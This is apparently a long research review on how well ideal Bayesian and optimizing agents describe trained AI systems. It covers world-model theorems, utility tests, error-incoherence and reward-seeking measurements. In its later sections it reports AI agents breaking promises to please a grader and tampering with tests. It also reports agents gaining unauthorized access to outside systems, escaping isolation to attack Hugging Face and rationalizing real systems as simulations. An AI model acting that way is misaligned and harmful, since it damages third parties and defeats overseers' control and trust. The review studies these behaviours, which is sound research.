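The optimal forecast depends on the coins used in training. Suppose each coin's probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and the two types were equally common. After three heads in four flips, the Bayesian forecast is 13/17, or about 0.76, rather than the 0.67 that is optimal when all biases are equally common. Only the surplus of heads over tails affects this forecast, so it is also 0.76 after 51 heads in 100 flips, when the coin is almost certainly close to fair. A network trained on all biases equally would forecast 0.51. The first network's training data included no fair coins, so even perfect training on that data would not improve its forecasts for them.

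Real training sets are finite. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that the loss on a fixed set of sequences is lowest for a predictor that reproduces the frequencies in that set, so a perfect optimizer would memorize its data. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), transformers mostly move between two Bayesian predictors, one whose prior covers only the tasks in the training set and one whose prior covers the wider population those tasks came from. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that, as training tasks become more varied, the first predictor no longer best describes the network, and the network does well on new tasks.

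*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies transformers trained on tasks that each correspond to a direction in space, all within a certain angle of one direction. The Bayesian predictor, which is optimal for the training tasks, gives no weight to directions outside that range, so its best estimate for a task outside it is the nearest direction inside. Transformers trained on a wide enough range did better on such tasks because they had not fitted the Bayesian solution.

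These results limit what we can predict about a trained network by calling it Bayesian. Outside the training tasks, two Bayesian predictors with different priors can disagree completely, and an analyst who chooses the prior after seeing the network's behavior can explain almost any behavior. Feder and Urbanke avoid this problem by fixing the prior in advance, which researchers can do when they generate the training data themselves.

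### Coin flips in language models

Nobody knows the right prior for a language model trained on much of the internet, so researchers have tried simpler tests, such as predicting coin flips. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models often start with a biased expectation about a coin but revise it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *BayesBench* (2026) compared models with the $(1+h)/(2+n)$ rule over 100 flips. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to one half and larger ones often became overconfident.

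A different prior could explain some of these differences, since people who write about coins mostly write about fair ones. Another check does not depend on the prior. If the order of the flips carries no information, a Bayesian forecast should not be expected to change with the next flip. After three heads in four, the forecast is 2/3. It would rise to 5/7 after a head and fall to 4/7 after a tail, and

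$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

In 2024, Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this condition on several simple tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general (recounted in *From Drift to Coherence*, 2026).

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but notes that a model's total loss can still be close to the Bayesian total. Closeness seems the right standard, because low loss never implied exact agreement. But anyone who wants to treat a language model as Bayesian then has to measure how far it departs from Bayesian prediction for the purpose at hand.

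### The good regulator theorem

An agent also has to act, and a good forecast is of little use to it unless the forecast affects what it does. The oldest result of this kind is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Their regulator responds to events in a system to keep the outcome steady, as a thermostat does. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same.

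Suppose a regulator varies between two actions in response to the same event, and the actions lead to different outcomes. Making the action that leads to the more common outcome slightly more likely would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response only when the outcome is the same either way, and the simplest one always responds to a given event with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to actions a model of the system. They concede that other optimal regulators are not models, but consider them needlessly complicated.

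This result is much weaker than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the table matching events to actions may list the same action for every event. If leaving a valve open keeps a tank at the right level in all weathers, the open valve counts as a model of the weather.

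Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that holds for every good regulator by changing what "model" means. Whenever an agent keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently attribute to it beliefs about the environment that are updated by what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial. An observer can attribute to a doorstop, for example, the single unchanging belief that the door is in a position where it will stay open. Because the theorem covers the doorstop as well as a detective who eliminates suspects as evidence comes in, good regulation alone does not show that an agent knows much.

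### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Later theorems require success at many different tasks, which a system with a trivial model, such as a doorstop, cannot achieve. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues then kept the environment fixed and varied the goals.

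Richens and colleagues study an agent that can see the whole state of a finite world, in which it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as reaching several states in order. The number of steps in the instruction is the goal's depth. They assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that an experimenter can then work out the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

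The method uses either-or bets. Suppose pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.3. The experimenter gives the agent a goal in which it must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 100 times. If it presses left, it succeeds when the lamp lights at most $k$ times; if it presses right, it succeeds when the lamp lights more than $k$ times. The agent cannot influence the lamp, so its only decision is which button to press. Pressing right succeeds with probability 0.54 when $k$ is 29, and pressing left succeeds with probability 0.55 when $k$ is 30. A perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at 30, and the experimenter divides 30 by 100 to get 0.3.

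A less than perfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two sides of the bet have fairly similar chances. The range of $k$ where this is true grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so it shrinks as a share of $n$. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the experimenter's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the lamp, the error is at most 0.067 when $\delta$ is 0.05 and the goals have depth 100. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could ($\delta$ = 0.9) still reveals the probability to within 0.02 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 10,000.

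Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step without having learned its environment's transition probabilities. Suppose one lever always turns a lamp on, a second always turns it off, and a third turns it on with some unknown probability. An agent that only has to set the lamp for the next moment can do so perfectly with the first two levers, without knowing anything about the third. Longer goals can require the agent to use the third lever repeatedly and plan around the results.

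### Random choices and average performance

Some of these assumptions are idealizations that later work has replaced. Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random choices, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. A condition like this is necessary because an agent that chose a button by coin toss and then followed through would always have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the lamp.

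The assumption that the agent does reasonably well on every goal is harder to defend. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. Their theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, but the world models they extracted were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem for this situation. It requires only that the agent's regret, as a share of the best possible chance of success, averages at most $\delta$ over the bets. The average error in the estimated probabilities is then at most

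$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\delta}{c}, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}, \quad c = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

plus a term of order $1/n$. Here $n$ is the number of attempts in each bet, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1/2 that the analyst chooses to separate clear bets from close ones. With $\gamma$ at 0.25, a bet is clear if the better side wins at least 75 percent of the time.

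The two terms come from the two kinds of bet, close and clear. A wrong choice on a close bet adds little regret, so an agent with low regret can still choose badly on these bets, but they make up at most about $t/\sqrt n$ of all bets. On a clear bet, choosing the worse side gives up at least two thirds of the achievable success. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 can therefore do this on at most 0.05/(2/3), or 7.5 percent, of bets.

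| Attempts per bet | From close bets | From clear bets | Total, without the $1/n$ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.09 |

More attempts shrink the first term but not the second. Moving $\gamma$ closer to one half lowers the second term, but never below the regret itself. This floor exists because an average can hide a complete failure on one lever. Suppose an agent bets perfectly on 19 levers and always picks the wrong side on the twentieth. Its average regret is at most 0.05 however long the bets are, yet its choices imply that the twentieth lever almost never works when in fact it almost always does. The worst-case theorem has no floor because it excludes agents like this.

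Relaxing the assumptions therefore weakens the conclusion gradually but doesn't reverse it. But an error of 0.25 in a probability is very large, so the theorem guarantees little for bets of moderate length. For an AI that has to be reliable, it also matters a lot whether the 5 percent of failures are spread across many levers or all concern one.

### What an agent has to remember

Real agents usually see only part of their surroundings and may need information from the past. Nayebi considers two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite choices on a clear bet. An agent whose memory is the same after both must do badly on at least one. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the agent confuses histories in this way in 30 percent of the tests on pairs of histories, its average regret is at least 0.1.

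Simple bets reveal less here than in the lever example. An agent that only has to bet for or against a hidden event makes the same choice whether the event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probability, the experimenter has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. Even then, the guarantee is loose, allowing a typical error of 0.32 with ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.05.

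*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, a delivery robot might serve two buildings with identical lobbies, where the elevator is on the left in one and on the right in the other. To do nearly as well as possible in both, the robot must reach the lobby with a different memory in each building, because nothing it sees there indicates which way to turn.

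Suppose the wrong turn loses the robot 1 point, and points count for 1 percent less with each later step. Suppose also that the robot always reaches the lobby on step 10, and that its total in each building is at most 0.1 points below the best possible. Its memories in the two buildings must then differ by at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If it reaches the lobby on step 100 instead, the minimum drops to 0.45, because a mistake that late lowers the total by less.

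A delivery robot that works in several buildings need not remember which one it is in if they differ only in the color of the basement and no delivery depends on that color. Yamin and colleagues show that an agent's memory must contain the local dynamics of its environment only if the agent can also use that memory to estimate the value of extra goals designed to test those dynamics.

### Knowledge without a format or a purpose

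None of these theorems describes how a network stores what it knows. The experimenter recovers the lamp's probability from the agent's choice of button for each value of $k$. An agent that looks up the correct button in a long table would give the same answer as one that stores the number 0.3 and calculates which button to press. Richens and colleagues therefore say they have shown that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also note that an agent can know more than its choices reveal, for instance if it has a good model but plans badly.

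The knowledge also covers only the kinds of questions that the tasks test. Suppose that in one world a hidden coin flip decides whether a light comes on, whatever the agent does, while in another world pressing a button reverses the coin's result. The light comes on half the time in both worlds, with or without the button. An agent can therefore predict the effects of its actions perfectly and still not know whether a light that came on when it didn't press the button would have stayed off if it had. Nayebi uses a case like this to prove that even optimal performance on the bets does not reveal such counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues add that coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

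The largest gap in the theorems about world models is goals, which the experimenter supplies in all of them. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Because their method needs the goal as an input, it cannot be used to discover an agent's goal. An accurate world model is equally useful for following instructions and for evading them. An agent that always wants to do as it is told and one that obeys only during tests could make the same bets and reveal the same world model.

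## How closely trained models resemble ideal agents

Theorems about low error take an agent's goal as given, so researchers have to test empirically whether a trained network has anything like a stable goal. Since 2025, several groups have tried this with language models.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs by answering A or B. They repeated each prompt ten times in most experiments, and they also swapped the order of the options.

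Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a normally distributed utility. Let $d$ be the mean utility of one outcome minus that of another, and let $s^2$ be the sum of the two variances. The model should then choose the first outcome with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $d$ is 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84 percent of the time.

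This fitted the larger models well. When they compared three random outcomes, their preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for coin tosses. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. In 20 small scenarios, the value these models gave a starting position more closely matched its likelihood of ending well. That pattern disappeared when the scenarios had absurd probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

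An expected utility maximizer would do all of this, and coherence arguments had led people to expect the trend with capability. But a system can rank outcomes consistently without having a goal. A program that always prefers whichever description comes first alphabetically has no circular preferences either. The lotteries and scenarios rule out anything that simple, but a model could pass these tests because it has learned how people rate outcomes, even if those ratings have little effect on what it does.

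Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time. That score may understate how closely their answers follow their utilities, because it counts only exact matches. A model that always named a close second would score zero, even though its choices had nearly the highest utility. However, the questions test only what a model says it would do, not what it does.

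Making models choose between A and B also hides some inconsistency. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered A whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated A as expressing indifference, and average over both orders to turn it into a 50–50 preference. With this averaging, utility functions predict the models' other choices much better.

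GPT-4o is unlikely to value the car at exactly $3,000, though. If it also answered A in both orders at $2,900 and at $3,100, it would have a preferential gap in Thornley's sense, not indifference. A trader who controlled the order of the options could then repeatedly buy the car from it for $2,900 and sell it back for $3,100. Three prices are too few to show whether this would work, and averaging over the two orders makes a gap look like indifference.

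In one respect, larger models looked less like the standard ideal agent. Mazeika and colleagues offered $1,000 now or some other sum after a delay of up to 60 months. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve, such as $1/(1+kt)$ after $t$ months, described their choices better, and a constant discount factor described them worse. With $k$ at 0.1, an agent takes $1,000 today over $1,080 next month, because the later sum is worth only $982 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth $455 and $470, so it plans to wait, and it changes its mind when the year is up. An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses itself like this. (The experiment always offered one of the sums immediately, so the reversal follows from the curve and nobody observed it.)

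The models' preferences do not look like a random draw of goals, whereas the power-seeking theorems count goals as if they were spread evenly over outcomes. More capable models had increasingly similar utilities, probably because they trained on overlapping data. They also gave less value to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. However, they objected more to having their strongest preferences reversed, as instrumental convergence would predict, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show any model resisting such a change. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

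### Errors that differ from one attempt to the next

An ideal agent with the wrong goal makes the same wrong choice every time it faces the same problem, unless two options are exactly tied. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail in this way. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

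Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

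The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

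Harder tasks take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. For each science question or software repair, they split a model's attempts at the median length. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones on average, but their errors were much less consistent.

This does not prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons at length without being told to, the attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong.

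As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers had much less bias than smaller ones but only somewhat less variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that a model learns the objective sooner than it learns to pursue it steadily.

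Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If variance accounts for 80 percent of the error of a single attempt, averaging eight attempts cuts it from 0.8 to 0.1 of the original error while the squared bias stays at 0.2, so variance's share falls to a third. A model whose errors are mostly inconsistent on single attempts can therefore make fairly systematic errors as part of a larger system that averages its attempts. Averaging helps little, however, once a model has taken an action it cannot undo.

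### A ratio that can rise as models improve

The LessWrong critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth would score as almost perfectly incoherent even though it is rarely wrong, while a rock, which always does the same thing, would score as perfectly coherent.

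Error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to average squared error, can depend closely on accuracy. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, which the model gives with probability $p$. If a right answer counts as 0 and a wrong one as 1, the average squared error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is therefore $1-p$. A model that errs half the time scores 0.5, and one that errs 1% of the time scores 0.99.

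The measure does capture a real difference between models that have the same error rate. Suppose one model always fails 10 of 100 questions and always passes the rest, while another fails every question a tenth of the time. Both are wrong on 10 percent of attempts, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second 0.9. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, so the objection does not undermine the finding on reasoning length. The critique itself acknowledges that the paper could have honestly reported such a finding. The comparison between small and large models is weaker because their accuracy differs.

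The critique also disputed how Hägele and colleagues summarized their results on size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In the experiment with the imitated optimizer, the small models were biased because they lacked ability, so they are a poor stand-in for an AI that can do the task but pursues a different goal.

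One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused much confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* described models as becoming more incoherent as they reasoned longer. The revised version describes their failures that way instead, and uses the term "error-incoherence" throughout. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent". They still consider their results a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

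The measurements are not enough to support that inference. The author who replied noted that the team had not studied another kind of consistency, whether a model's errors within a single attempt all tend the same way. An AI that chooses a different bad plan on each attempt but carries each one out with great persistence would score high on error-incoherence and could still do a lot of damage.

A commenter on the critique also distinguished how well an agent coordinates its parts, relative to how well it could, from how much it coordinates in total. The commenter thought Google was less coherent in the first sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is now far more capable. Similarly, an agent's regret can grow even as its results improve, if the results of the best possible policy improve faster.

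Hägele and colleagues also point out that bias has two sources. A model may fail to pursue the objective it was trained on, or that objective may differ from what its developers intended. They believe the second source contributed little to the bias in their tasks, but worry that it would become the main source in capable models with badly specified objectives.

### Beliefs about the grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, usually automatically. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims for a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

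Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the style that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents describe only what people and graders want, never how an AI responds, so the model has no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

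Both parts of the design matter. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might adopt that taste, assuming users shared it. If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, a capable model might have recognized a test and answered accordingly.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The model had leaned that way before the training.

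The method was then applied to four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew during training. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

Another test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

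| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by 68 in the late one. A perfect reward maximizer would always break the promise under one belief and never under the other, so training had moved the model closer to that ideal under both beliefs. A second test, about falsifying records, gave a similar pattern.

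Drexler argued that reinforcement learning need not produce systems that seek reward, and these results don't contradict him. But this run did produce some reward-seeking, and modeling the trained system as a reward maximizer fits the late snapshot better than the early one. Training that rewards cheating has a stronger effect. On a simple choice of coding style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open OpenAI model that had learned to tamper with its tests, and from 2 to 15 points in a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

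The upward trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the test was badly designed. They also define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, which covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that wants a good score for some other reason, such as avoiding further training. The two might behave very differently when nobody is grading.

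### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation with a toy mathematical model. A trick that works in only one training environment earns reward only there, while reasoning about what the grader will reward can earn reward in all of them.

Suppose that in any environment a model finds a trick specific to that environment in one attempt in 100, thinks about the grader in one attempt in 10,000, and always earns reward when it does either. Ten million training attempts in one environment reinforce the trick 100,000 times and thinking about the grader 1,000 times. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments with different tricks, training reinforces each trick only 100 times, but still reinforces thinking about the grader 1,000 times. With 100 environments, training reinforces each trick as often as thinking about the grader.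 If thinking about the grader were ten times rarer, this would take 1,000 environments.

The toy model has a similar boundary. Reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary is roughly a straight line when the initial probability of reward-seeking and the variety in training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

But the same argument implies that varied training favors anything that helps in many environments, including arithmetic and careful reading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect varied training to produce general strategies, but experiments are needed to show which ones a model learns.

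### Models that pursued a task too far

Experiments like these use artificial conflicts. In 2026, some models also did real harm during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic analyzed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

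Some of the models' behavior fits that of an ideal optimizer with a narrow goal. They kept working on the assigned exercise for about 10 to 34 hours, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, looked for money and accounts because its plan required them. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will acquire resources, but this model tried to do so only for the assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the exercise, coordination between models or attempts to evade oversight.

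Other parts of Mythos 5's behavior do not fit the ideal-agent model. It kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since the model's instructions described a simulation and the copies saw each piece without context. But Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing. An ideal agent has no use for this bias, because it would want to find out whether outsiders were real if it cared about them, and would not need to believe they were imaginary if it didn't.

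Replays of the incident give clearer evidence. Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task did not name. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 percent when one of its own turns had followed the reminder, and 40 percent when three had. Without a reminder, it never stopped. An ideal agent would give the same instruction the same weight three turns later.

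Anthropic also found variation between attempts. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic replayed the incident, the model usually continued. A single run could therefore be very persistent even though a rerun might have ended differently, and error-incoherence does not measure this combination.

These results are limited because AI graders judged many of the replays and the replays could not fully reproduce the original conditions. The incidents are also rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Capability alone does not explain the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of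 the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training account for some of the improvement.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The AI evaluation organization METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

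Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. An agent that wants a high score then has a reason to cheat, while an agent that wants to do what its developers intended has a reason to report the problem. The reward-seeking model therefore predicts the general direction of these agents' behavior, as it predicted the late o3 snapshot's broken promises.

It does less well on the details. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce answers that would have passed. They did not rely on it because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. An ideal agent could make the same mistake, since it can have false beliefs. But some agents also risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent that maximizes only its own score would not do this, but one that values the group's success would.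 So might an agent that reasons as Meulemans and colleagues' agents do and expects its copies to make the same sacrifice.

METR's evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and it comes only from agents that joined in. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. If the utility function can be chosen freely, the ideal-agent model fits selfish and self-sacrificing agents equally well, so fitting it to the incident afterwards gives it only weak support. A prediction requires fixing the goal beforehand. For example, one could measure a model's reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues did, forecast how often it would cheat on an impossible task, and then run the test in a secure environment.

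## Ideal optimizers as worst-case bounds

One defense of the ideal agent is that it provides a worst case, even if real AI systems look nothing like it. If a design stays safe with a perfect optimizer inside it, the argument goes, it will stay safe with anything weaker, so nobody needs to know how well the ideal agent describes a trained network. Engineers similarly test a bridge with a load heavier than any truck that will cross it, which works because a heavier load strains the bridge more. The argument works for AI only if stronger optimizers are at least as dangerous as weaker ones.

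### The unlimited eavesdropper

Cryptography has a clear example in the one-time pad, which keeps a message secret even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the two of them have tossed a coin that nobody else saw. If it landed heads, Alice sends the bit unchanged, and if it landed tails, she sends the opposite bit. An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 learns nothing about the secret bit, because a 1 was equally likely whichever bit Alice had in mind. With a fresh toss for every bit, the method protects a message of any length.

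The guarantee also covers weaker eavesdroppers, because the unlimited one can do anything they can and wants exactly what Alice wants to prevent. Nothing worse than its best attack can therefore happen to her, as long as nobody steals the record of the coin tosses.

### Exploratory engineering and the omni test

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) looked for a way to foresee the hazards of AI systems that nobody had built yet. Testing and formal verification apply only to particular existing systems, so they proposed working out how broad classes of agents would behave from the agents' mathematical form. They took the term "exploratory engineering" from Drexler, who had used it for studying what the laws of physics allow before anyone can build it.

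Muehlhauser and Hibbard's examples are computable relatives of AIXI. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would seize control of their own reward signal, much as rats in the 1950s stopped eating and kept pressing a lever that stimulated their brains' reward circuitry. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that gets its rewards from people would try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism. Muehlhauser and Hibbard conclude only that such models reveal problems worth researching. They do not claim that a design safe for an AIXI-like agent is safe for every weaker agent, and they grant that AIXI may not lead to useful designs.

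*Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, comes closer to that claim. His *omni test* requires an advanced AI to stay aligned, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. He would treat any predicted failure as a bug. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would make its software blow up a rocket, it would fix the software even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the crash would reveal a more general flaw.

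Some natural safety plans fail this test. Programmers who intend to watch for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button assume that the AI cannot gain ability faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI detect such gains and pause itself until someone approves.

In *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looks for training methods that avoid "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, however neural networks turn out to work. He proposes a method, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it fails. In one story, an AI predicts what a set of cameras will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. The AI picks a plan that makes the cameras show convincing fake footage, because the footage looks better than any real future. Christiano rejects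 the method because this story is plausible, even though he does not know how likely it is. He expects this approach to be faster than studying typical behavior, since it is often easier to think of one failure than to describe what a network usually does.

### When the perfect optimizer is not the worst case

A bound has to cover every behavior the real system could show. Let $S$ be the set of those behaviors and $V(b)$ the value to us of behavior $b$. Analyzing a perfect optimizer gives the value of a single behavior, $b^*$, which scores highest on the optimizer's target. This is a valid bound only if

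$$V(b^*) \le V(b) \quad \text{for every } b \text{ in } S.$$

The condition can easily fail, because an optimizer maximizes its own target and not our loss.

| | Score on the AI's target | Value to us |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 6 |
| Plan B | 8 | −50 |

Suppose plan A is worth 6 to us and plan B is worth −50. A perfect optimizer picks plan A. A weaker AI that overlooks plan A a fifth of the time, and then picks plan B, is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 50, or −5.2, on average. Making the ideal agent more powerful doesn't fix the worst-case argument. Its new options might include something worse than plan B or better than plan A, but we still wouldn't know how often a weaker AI picks plan B.

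Training can produce a model that behaves worse than a perfect optimizer would. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes training that moves a model step by step toward higher reward. Suppose the model's outputs earn 2 points on average at first, a harmful output earns 5, and the best output, which is also the most useful, earns 10. A perfect optimizer would choose the best output. Because 5 is above the model's current average, training can instead move the model toward the harmful output and stall there.

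The bound holds again if the AI's goal is exactly opposed to ours, like the eavesdropper's, because the plan the AI ranks highest is then the one that hurts us most. A cautious designer can assume this about any AI whose goal is unknown. With plans A and B, the designer would prepare for −50, and nothing worse could happen. But a capable AI nearly always has some terrible plan available, so on this assumption the only protection is to limit what it can do.

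The bound also holds if harm rises with optimization, so that the highest-scoring behavior is the most harmful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt.

| Response | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

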